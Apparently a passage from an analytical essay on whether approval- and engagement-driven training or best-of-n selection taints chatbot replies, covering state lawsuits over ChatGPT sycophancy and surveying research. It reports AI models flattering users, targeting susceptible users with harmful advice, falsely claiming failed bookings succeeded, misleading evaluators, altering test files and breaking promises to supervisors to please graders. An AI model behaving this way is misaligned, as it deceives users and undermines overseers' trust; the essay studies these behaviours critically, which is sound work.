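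### What the states accuse OpenAI of

In June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI profits when ChatGPT affirms whatever users tell it. It calls sycophancy a feature "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations", and alleges that longer conversations bring OpenAI training data and paid subscriptions. The alleged unfair practices include offering a product with features that promote compulsive and prolonged use, and offering one that feigns human emotions to win trust and increase engagement.

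All of this treats the design as the fault. In the count for defective design, the state claims that ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, that its dangers outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have built a chatbot without the harmful features. The state mentions reinforcement from human trainers and the use of conversations to improve the model, but it doesn't identify a reward or a rating as OpenAI's wrongdoing in any of the ten counts.

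The state cites particular replies as evidence, such as those to Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded over several weeks that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. ChatGPT told Brooks that he needed a paid subscription to work out the theory, and he bought one immediately. Judging that advice by its causal history requires knowing why ChatGPT gave it, since the advice might be innocent if ChatGPT gave it only because the task needed a larger model. The design claim does not depend on why ChatGPT gave the advice.

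The complaint also contains figures that could support a system-level argument. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of their communications and flattered him in 91%. A *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". These rates do not show how much of the agreement came from training for approval or engagement. Many of the users may have been right, and a model that had only imitated human conversation might also say "yes" far more often than "no". To show that training tilted the answers, someone would have to compare ChatGPT with a similar model that OpenAI had trained differently.

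Eight more states sued on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but used the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. They say it then abuses this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping to plan violence. Here too the design and the replies have different roles in the argument, since the states use the agreeable manner to explain why people trusted the dangerous replies.

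Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public by letting people think ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety for profit. This resembles the complaint against the casino, which misrepresents its wheel to every player whatever number comes up. OpenAI responds that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

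The public may still learn what OpenAI rewarded in training. New York and California lead a coalition of states in a wider investigation, and ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York has subpoenaed documents on user engagement and retention and on the internal policies that govern OpenAI's models. These documents could show whether the company chose to reward engagement, what it knew about the effects and which alternatives it rejected.

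*OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, in the legal newsletter The Innovation Attorney, describes a theory that comes closer to making the training signal itself the fault. It concerns a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. On this theory, a company may have committed an unfair practice if it designs a product to maximise approval at the expense of accuracy, knows about the conflict and releases the product without adequate testing. As on the system-level view, the wrong is the developer's policy, but the people affected are the users who received a sycophantic reply on an important matter. Someone whom ChatGPT flattered about a medical symptom would count as affected without having to prove that a differently trained model would have been more candid, but someone who asked for 17 × 24 would not count.

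## When training and selection yield the same messages

On the generation-time view, it matters morally whether a developer runs the scorer during the conversation or uses it beforehand to train the model. On the system-level view, this matters only if the replies differ. How far they differ is partly a mathematical question.

### Two ways to reach 81.5%

Suppose reinforcement learning works perfectly and finds the best trade-off, for a given prompt, between a high reward and the penalty for drifting from the base model. The result has a simple form, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, take as their starting point:

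new probability of a reply = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

The developer chooses β, which sets how heavily training penalizes drift, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Only differences in reward matter. If one reply scores β more than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by e, or about 2.7. A large β leaves the model almost unchanged, while a β close to zero puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring reply.

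Best-of-*n* also has an exact formula. F is the chance that a single draft scores no higher than a given reply, and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. All *n* drafts score no higher than the reply with probability Fⁿ, and all score strictly lower with probability Gⁿ, so the program sends that reply with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ.

As before, suppose the base model flatters the user in 10% of its replies. Suppose also that the scorer gives every flattering reply one score and every other reply a lower one, and that the program breaks ties at random. Best-of-16 then sends a reply without flattery only when all 16 drafts lack it. The probability of that is 0.9¹⁶, or 18.5%, so 81.5% of users get flattery.

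Training reaches the same figure if it raises the odds of flattery from 1:9 to about 4.4:1, a factor of 39.6. Under the formula, the gap between the two rewards, divided by β, must then be ln 39.6, or about 3.68. If a flattering message scores one point more than one without flattery, the developer needs a β of about 0.27.

The scorer treats all flattering replies alike, and all replies without flattery alike, so neither procedure changes how likely replies within each group are relative to one another. Since the percentage of flattering replies also matches, each exact reply has the same chance of reaching the user under both systems, even though one writes 16 drafts and discards 15 while the other writes only one.

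Both systems have also drifted equally far from the base model. Researchers often gave the KL divergence of best-of-*n* as ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 1.84 nats for 16 drafts. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, the model has two equally likely outputs, and the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. In the flattery example, the true divergence is 1.42 nats, and it could never exceed ln 10, about 2.30, because extra drafts make no difference once every reply is flattering. The bound is nearly exact when the scorer ranks every reply differently and each reply is improbable, which is usually true of long replies.

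### A scorer with three grades

The perfect match depends on the scorer having only two grades. Suppose that 9% of the base model's replies contain mild praise and 1% contain lavish praise, and that the scorer gives 0 points for no praise, 1 for mild and 2 for lavish. With β at about 0.36, training again produces praise in 81.5% of replies, but the mix of mild and lavish praise no longer matches the mix that selection produces.

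| Reply contains | Base model | Best-of-16 | Ideal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No praise | 90% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Mild praise | 9% | 66.6% | 29.5% |
| Lavish praise | 1% | 14.9% | 52.0% |

Best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, while training also uses how far apart they are. Best-of-16 can make a reply at most 16 times as likely as it was, so lavish praise that started at 1% stays below 16% however high it scores. The training formula has no such limit.

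Those distances may not mean anything. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that annotators usually supply only comparisons, and doubt that there is a true numerical reward beyond the ranking those comparisons imply. A developer who shared that doubt could train on ranks instead. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, show that best-of-*n* is exactly the optimum of ordinary KL-regularised training for one particular reward. Apart from a correction for ties, that reward is the logarithm of the share of base-model replies that score no higher than the given reply. The corresponding β is 1/(*n* − 1), or 1/15 for 16 drafts.

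In the table, the gap between lavish and mild praise would then be only about a fifth of the gap between mild praise and none. With the two-grade scorer, the same recipe gives 3.68 again. So for any scorer and any number of drafts, an ideal version of route C sends the same replies as route B with the same frequencies. A defender of the generation-time view therefore cannot rely on the two methods always differing in what they send.

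### How close they come with an ordinary scorer

Developers mostly train on the scores themselves, so theorists have asked how far the results differ from best-of-*n*. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) first proves that if any method drifts no further than ideal training does and earns an average reward within a small amount ε of the ideal, its distribution of replies must lie within ε/β nats of the ideal one. The closer the method's reward is to the ideal, the less its replies can differ from those of ideal training.

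They also prove that best-of-*n* and ideal training become equivalent as replies grow longer, but under two severe assumptions. The model must choose each token without regard to the ones before it, so it could not write a coherent sentence, and the reward must be a sum of separate rewards for the tokens. Still, in a small example with three possible symbols and sequences of ten, best-of-3 already came very close to ideal training.

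Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, relax the first assumption by letting each token depend on a fixed length of preceding text. The equivalence still holds, but only in the sense that the divergence per token vanishes, so small differences could still add up over a long reply. The number of drafts must also grow exponentially with length. At a drift of 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token reply requires about 148 drafts and a 2,000-token reply about 485 million.

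Balasundaram and Rameshwar also find that, for single-token outputs with no tied scores, the two methods agree exactly only when the scores are bunched just below a maximum and thin out exponentially beneath it. This condition doesn't apply to the flattery example, because so many of its replies have the same score. The theorems therefore don't guarantee a match with realistic numbers of drafts, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) makes the same point about finite cases in general.

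A small change to route B closes most of the gap. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) set the number of drafts for each prompt to one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution. If the base model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this method needs at most 0.007 nats more drift than ideal training to reach the same average reward. They describe it as a stand-in for reinforcement learning that avoids training a new model for each value of β.

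Experiments give similar results for the quality of the replies. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a large model in place of human judges and trained smaller scorers on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They applied each scorer to 8,192 replies to each of 128 prompts, either picking the best of up to 8,192 or reweighting all of them by the exponential formula. In both cases the best achievable quality grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest scorer, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation under best-of-*n* and 99.1% under reweighting. How much the scorer had learned limited both methods. But reweighting finished replies only imitates the ideal result of training, and Aouad and colleagues did not change the parameters of the model that wrote the replies.

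Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran both methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and found that reinforcement learning drifted much further from the base model than best-of-*n* did for the same improvement. Best-of-*n* searches close to the base model, so its drift grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model that the last step produced, and without a penalty the drift grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them by the scorer's own ratings instead of by drift. A real trained chatbot could therefore flatter as often as route B does and still differ from it in ways unrelated to flattery.

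### Turning winners into parameters

Route D, which trains a model to imitate winning drafts, can produce the same result without reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this method rejection sampling and notes that developers have documented its details poorly.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models of that name, describes a well-known example. For the first several versions, Meta used only this method to train on its reward models. After that, it also applied reinforcement learning to the model that had learned from the winners, before sampling again. The resulting chatbot's history included both route D and route C.

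Sessa and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, developed a method that copies best-of-*n* more closely. Training a model to imitate the winning drafts teaches it to cover everything that best-of-*n* might send, but the model may still write replies that best-of-*n* would rarely send. They therefore add a second objective that pushes the model's own replies towards those that best-of-*n* favours. In a summarisation test with eight drafts, training on both objectives kept the model close to the best-of-8 distribution by both measures, while training on either one alone did not.

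They also use the fact that the better of two winners, each of which beat one rival, is the best of four. A developer can train a model to imitate its own best-of-2, then repeat the process with the resulting model. In the flattery example, if the imitation is perfect, the share of flattering replies rises from 10% to 19%, then 34%, 57% and 81.5%. A single draft from the final model is then equivalent to the best of 16 drafts from the original.

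Companies have used both routes to make chatbots engaging. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a Chai Research app on which people talk to chatbots designed as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers used route B in this live product. They trained a scorer on signs of engagement, such as whether the user replied again, and had it choose among several drafts of each message while the language model's parameters stayed fixed. They mention reinforcement learning with the same scorer as an alternative, and present their selection method, best-of-*n*, as a quick and convenient first step towards it.

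Meta's more recent work on social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger follows route D. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) rebuilt their set of winning replies for each new model, using prompts from recent user conversations. They selected the winners using a model of annotators' preferences and predictions of whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. They trained the model on these replies, then applied further preference training and reinforcement learning. A user of the finished chatbot may read a single draft that was never compared with others, written by a model that learned from drafts chosen to keep people talking.

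The same procedure is common where no reader's reaction is involved. For *Marathoner* (2026), researchers collected 40,820 attempts at computer tasks by the model Kimi K3, keeping only those that passed every automatic test, and trained a smaller model to imitate them. *WHALE* (2026) describes repeatedly training a model on its own accepted attempts. In both cases, the attempts were selected because they worked. Training on selected outputs can pass on a taint only if those outputs were selected for their effect on people.

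### Cleaning a message by training on it

Suppose an operator runs route B on Monday, with 16 drafts and the scorer that prefers flattery. Overnight the operator trains a copy of the model on Monday's winners, and on Tuesday the copy answers users with a single draft each. If the imitation is perfect, 81.5% of users get flattery on both days, and any particular flattering reply is equally likely on either day. On the generation-time view, Monday's flattery may be tainted but Tuesday's cannot be, because nobody compared drafts on Tuesday.

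A defender could accept this result, but then the operator can remove the moral defect from tomorrow's messages by carrying out the suspect procedure on a large scale today. The same step would make flattery cheaper to produce, since writing 16 drafts costs about 16 times as much as writing one.

Alternatively, the defender could say that Tuesday's flattery is tainted because it results from Monday's comparisons. But then a comparison made for one person's message can taint a message to someone else. Taint would then depend on training history, which contradicts the main claim of the generation-time view.

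On causal-history views, taint depends on why a message occurs, not how often, and two systems can send the same messages for different reasons. This is a good reply to any argument that moves straight from equal frequencies to equal taint. Two counties, for example, might have juries that are equally harsh on defendants. In one, most people are harsh, and the clerk draws jurors by lot. In the other, most people are lenient, and the clerk interviews candidates until the jury has the same make-up. Only the second clerk has packed a jury, though nobody could tell from a list of the jurors' opinions. Similarly, a base model that had imitated a great many sales letters might flatter 81.5% of users without anyone having selected its replies for their effect.

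This reply defends causal-history views in general but gives little support to the generation-time view. Suppose a third clerk strikes the lenient people off the jury roll in January and draws every jury for the rest of the year by lot. Nobody compares candidates for any particular trial, yet these juries seem just as packed as the ones chosen by interview. Routes C and D are similar, because the model draws its reply at random from probabilities that somebody has already altered in favour of what pleases people.

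Intention, if that is what matters, can be present or absent under any of these routes. The third clerk meant to pack the juries, but a developer who trains on approval may never have wanted flattery. The operator of route B may not have wanted it either, and may only have installed a scorer that turned out to reward it.

The line between comparing drafts for one message and training is also hard to draw. Suppose best-of-16 picks the café reply on Monday and the operator stores it. On Tuesday another user sends the same question, and the program sends the stored reply. Nobody compared drafts for the second user, but it would be arbitrary to call the reply tainted for the first user and clean for the second. A model that has learned to recite the winning reply also stores it, and a model that has learned to open the same way when someone asks about a bakery stores it less exactly. The connection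 to Monday's comparison weakens as the new question becomes less like the old one, and no step looks like the point where taint disappears. This is easier to explain if taint comes in degrees than if it depends on whether somebody compared drafts for the particular message.

The two days do differ in what an operator can find out afterward. An operator who saves Monday's drafts can see what each user would have read without the scorer, assuming the first draft would have been sent. About 10% of users would have received flattery anyway, another 71.5% received it only because of the scorer, and the operator can tell from the drafts which users are in each group. Tuesday's system changed just as many replies, but there are no unsent drafts to show which ones. Monday's users can therefore prove a complaint more easily, but that doesn't mean Tuesday's users have less reason to complain.

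### Where the two come apart

Real systems depart from the ideal, and some departures matter morally. For example, a scorer's mistake can affect the two methods very differently. Suppose one base-model draft in 10,000 contains an odd phrase that the scorer overrates, placing it 12β above a plain reply. Best-of-16 would send the phrase to about 0.16% of users. In the flattery example, ideal training would put it in about 77% of replies, because training multiplies the phrase's odds relative to a plain reply by exp(12), which is more than 160,000. An actual training run would reach that rate only if it sampled the phrase often enough to reinforce it.

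Best-of-*n* has a version of the same problem when *n* is large. Khalaf and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the draft with the highest score tends to be one that the scorer has overrated. They prove that, as *n* grows, the true quality of the replies either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once, so raising *n* can improve the replies up to a point and then make them worse. Sriraman and Block find that, with a well-chosen *n*, best-of-*n* is as good at winning comparisons as any method of picking among samples, but too large an *n* still exploits the scorer's errors.

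An overrated phrase that pleases nobody poses the same problem for causal-history views as flattery that only language-model judges favour. The phrase doesn't meet Pepp and colleagues' condition, but it may still be manipulative on Klenk's indifference view, and the user gets a worse reply whether or not it is manipulative.

The methods also differ on prompts that training didn't cover. The formula for ideal training applies to each prompt separately, but a real model uses one set of parameters for all prompts, so what it learns on some prompts affects its replies to others. Suppose a user writes, "Be blunt, I have had enough encouragement." A scorer that takes the request into account will rate a draft without flattery higher, and best-of-16 will almost certainly produce one. A trained model may still flatter this user, as it learned to do on other prompts. Its reply is then worse than the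 one best-of-16 would select, because the scorer that would have marked it down runs only during training.

Best-of-*n* can only find what the base model already writes occasionally. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) identifies this as the central premise of all such methods. Repeated rounds of training are less restricted, as in the earlier example of three rhetorical touches that almost never appear together in a batch of 16 drafts.

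The generation-time view has its strongest support when the scorer has information about the listener that the model lacks. Suppose half of all users enjoy flattery and half dislike it, and the scorer has a record of how each user reacted in the past. Best-of-16 then sends flattery to 81.5% of those who enjoy it and practically never to the others, or to about 41% of users overall. A trained model without access to the records could also flatter 41% of users, but it would flatter both groups at the same rate. Route B uses the records to aim flattery at the people who are susceptible to it, which does seem worse than a general habit of flattering.

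This case depends on what the system knows about the user, though, not on when selection happens. If the operator adds the same record to the prompt, training can teach the model to flatter only the users who like flattery, and under the formula it can again match best-of-16 within each group. A scorer given only the café message cannot target particular users, however many drafts it compares.

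## What training on approval and engagement does to replies

In 2024, Williams and colleagues showed that training can teach a model to treat susceptible users differently from other users. They rewarded Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, for thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one of their four settings, a user tells a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drugs or theft. In another, a user asks a chatbot to book a trip, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. The researchers collected ratings of the model's conversations, trained the model on them, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

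In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded replies that a sensible person would have rated poorly. Within a few rounds, the therapist was encouraging drug use and theft, and the booking assistant was claiming that failed bookings had gone through.

### Bad advice for two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic. Most users gave a thumbs-up to sound advice, and only a minority rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The background notes that the model saw about each user described this minority as gullible or dependent on the therapist. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the others appropriate advice. The result held when the notes no longer mentioned gullibility.

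This pattern is hard to reconcile with the inheritance view. The model advised both groups using the same parameters, shaped by the same ratings, so if training taints every output, it taints the sound advice as well as the encouragement. But the model gave sound advice before anyone rated it, and the ratings left that habit in place for 98% of users. The ratings produced the encouragement, which was rare before. Approval also helped preserve the sound advice, but that gives the users who received it no grounds for complaint. On the feature-by-feature view, the sound advice would pass the test because a signal that rewarded accuracy would also have preserved it, while the encouragement would fail.

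Harmful habits learned in one version of a setting consistently carried over to other versions, and often to different settings. Yet standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language often showed no change, and they showed none when 2% of users were susceptible. At that rate, an auditor who read 100 conversations with randomly chosen users would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

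The researchers tried to repair the model by adding standard safety data, up to three quarters of the training material. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on the safety tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. The booking assistant then stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Although a friend could ask this innocently, the assistant asked it because users who gave up on the trip never found out that the booking had failed.

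The experiments involved no real people. They show what training can do if some users reward bad advice, but not how many users do. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough for training to have this effect. They also found that harmful behaviour increased in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

Taint may spread differently when the ratings come from users rather than paid annotators. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what pleases annotators on average, and their ratings mostly favour habits that it applies to everyone. A user's own messages reveal a good deal about the person who will rate the reply, so users' ratings make it possible for the model to learn a separate manner for each kind of user.

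### The flattering update to GPT-4o

User ratings can also change how a model treats people in general. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

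OpenAI's update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used fresher data and stored facts from earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially thought that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

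OpenAI had tested the update before launch. It generally did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users. Those results included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward was based on. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups by flattery would probably do well on that test.

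Of all the evidence, this episode comes closest to what the inheritance view predicts. A person who had never rated a reply could open ChatGPT that weekend and read flattery that other people's ratings had helped produce. But the account is far from showing an effect on every reply. OpenAI published no figures for how often flattery appeared before and after, and it changed several things at once, so the account does not show how much the ratings alone contributed.

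OpenAI's first repair is a problem for the view that training history alone settles whether a model's replies are tainted. Late on the Sunday, before withdrawing the model, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. It says this mitigated much of the harm. The new instructions made the replies less sycophantic, although the model's training history had not changed. This is no surprise on the system-level view. A defender of a causal-history view can say that the instructions helped to explain the plainer replies, but is then no longer judging those replies by the training alone.

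### What the rater cannot check

A model might also learn to make wrong answers look right, which is harder to notice than flattery. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this happens under ordinary approval training. They trained one model of about seven billion parameters to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another of similar size to write programs. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest automatic tests, a stand-in for the quick checks that people tend to run.

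The researchers then paid 35 readers and 10 student programmers to judge the answers, giving them three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training. They accepted 6 to 14 percentage points more of the trained models' answers, although those answers were hardly more often correct.

| Task and source of reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
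|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, the model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Its incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues also trained a version on correctness. When that version was wrong, it misled people far less often, which suggests that the persuasive manner came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. This comparison is close to the one the feature-by-feature view requires.

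The experiment now looks much weaker as evidence about normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined its code and found that the stories were cut during training from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. The shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases, by a language model's estimate. The reward models received no part of the story. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could score only how plausible its argument sounded.

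Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories to both, switched to a newer model and prompted it to reason before answering. Training with general preferences as the reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task they found milder problems of the same kind, such as a limit on program length that may have favoured dense code. The lead author of the original study told them that the limited information was intentional, but the published paper does not mention this.

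Together, the two studies support the earlier worry that annotators can reward only what seems true to them, and suggest that how much this matters depends on what they can check. Approval training could therefore taint a confident sentence about an obscure clause of the café lease but not one about arithmetic, even if the same annotator rated both.

### False claims in a few posts out of a hundred

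El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied models that compete for an audience. Two models of about eight billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the winning versions, which is route D with two drafts. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each version. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

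The trained models usually beat their untrained versions, by up to 7.5 percentage points. El and Zou asked real people in only one case, and they preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). El and Zou also used another language model to check the texts for misconduct, which was more common after training in nine of the ten categories of result they highlight.

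The best-known figure from this study, a 188.6% increase in disinformation in social media posts, is for Qwen. With training, the share of Qwen's posts in which the judge found disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. That difference is too large to put down to chance. One of the false posts gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the news article said at least 78. The same training reduced the share of Llama's posts with disinformation from 7.78% to 5.53%.

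Other results are less secure. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 57% under the first method, but this is a change from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15, which could easily be chance. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures come from Llama, but from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%.

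The tone of the election messages changed more widely. The judge found populist rhetoric in 26.7% of Qwen's messages before training and 30.0% after. If the untrained model stands in for one trained on a better signal, the degree of taint is about 11%, since most of the populism was there already. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is rarer, but its degree of taint is about 65%. How common a feature is therefore doesn't show how much of it is due to the training.

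### Habits that come along for the ride

A feature can also spread without pleasing anyone. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average value of a trait. If training multiplies the probability of each reply by some weight *w*, and *z* records whether the reply has a given trait, then in the simplest case:

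change in the trait's frequency = covariance of *w* and *z* / average of *w*

The covariance is positive if replies with the trait tend to receive larger weights, whatever the reason. Suppose that 60% of the base model's replies with praise contain an exclamation mark, against 20% of its other replies. Praise started at 10% in the earlier example, so exclamation marks start at 24%. If training rewards praise but not exclamation marks, and raises praise to 81.5%, exclamation marks still rise to about 53%. Soubki and colleagues found that such predictions closely matched the behaviour of language models during reinforcement learning.

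The feature-by-feature test wrongly counts hitchhiking features as tainted. If the replacement signal left praise at 10%, the test would give the exclamation marks a degree of taint of 54%. But their effect on readers does not explain why they became common, so they are a by-product under Pepp and colleagues' condition. In the terms Sober uses in the book that describes the reading class, there was selection *for* praise but only selection *of* exclamation marks. A better test would compare replies that are alike in their praise and check whether exclamation marks still became more common.

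The equation also provides a more precise alternative to the inheritance view. A trait that does not covary with the reward stays equally common however long training lasts, except for changes caused by chance or by the side effects of adjusting shared parameters. Selection can therefore act on every reply a model writes during training and still leave many of their features unchanged.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, pursues the same idea. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it across several models and reinforcement-learning set-ups. The aim is to find what makes bad traits spread, so that developers can remove the cause. With such measurements, a developer could tell whether flattery spread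 because raters liked it or because it tended to accompany something else they liked.

### Can a model learn to pursue approval?

None of the effects described so far requires the model to think about approval. Even in the study by Williams and colleagues, where the model singled out susceptible users, it almost always justified bad advice in its written reasoning by appealing to the user's well-being. That reasoning may not show how the model reached its reply, but it reads more like an excuse for a trained habit than a plan to win a thumbs-up.

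The contrast between being shaped by a reward and searching for one becomes less useful if training can also teach a model to work out what will win approval and act on it. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking, which people often confuse. A reward-hacking model gets a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. A reward-seeking model reasons about what would be rewarded and acts on that, and it may behave well. A café chatbot that opens plainly because it predicts that its graders dislike flattery would be seeking reward without hacking it.

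Such a model is hard to identify, because it behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies write code the way the grader supposedly likes it, the model is more sensitive to the grader than to OpenAI's leadership. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model might recognise a test.

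Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities training run with no safety training. None of them was the o3 that OpenAI released. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training, so later versions probably had not just become better at absorbing documents.

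They also tested honesty. They had the model promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then gave it a task it could complete only by breaking the promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty. When the two preferences were swapped, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what the grader was described as rewarding.

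Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained versions of two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that learned to pass coding tests by altering the test files. On a measure of one coding habit, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The evidence that ordinary training increases reward-seeking comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) failed to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. Højmark and colleagues, who needed many attempts to make their documents work, warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that it does not seek reward or that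 the method needs adjusting. Some readers of o3's working text concluded that the model was just trying to get reward, but *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* argues that the right conclusion is "we can't tell what it is".

*Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader wants helps on almost every task, while a trick that passes one kind of test helps only on that kind. In the paper's simple mathematical model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, even if it was very rare at the start. This is still a hypothesis about real systems, though companies do train chatbots on a great variety of tasks.

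All these measurements concern graders of code, and a preference for single quotation marks is not an attempt to influence a person. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might reason about graders in programming tasks but rely on user-pleasing habits in ordinary conversation. They built a version of gpt-oss-120b that was meant to please users. To do this, they instructed the model to act on users' behalf, then trained it on the results with the instruction removed. On three of four sets of tasks, that version still slightly favoured the grader when pleasing the grader conflicted with pleasing the user. None of these studies measured whether a chatbot giving personal advice seeks the approval of the person it advises.

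### How far the pressure reaches

Broad changes in tone, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy and the extra populism in Qwen's election messages, come closest to the uniform pressure that the inheritance view predicts. But even these are changes in how often a feature appears, and the new reward may not have affected a plain answer to a factual question.

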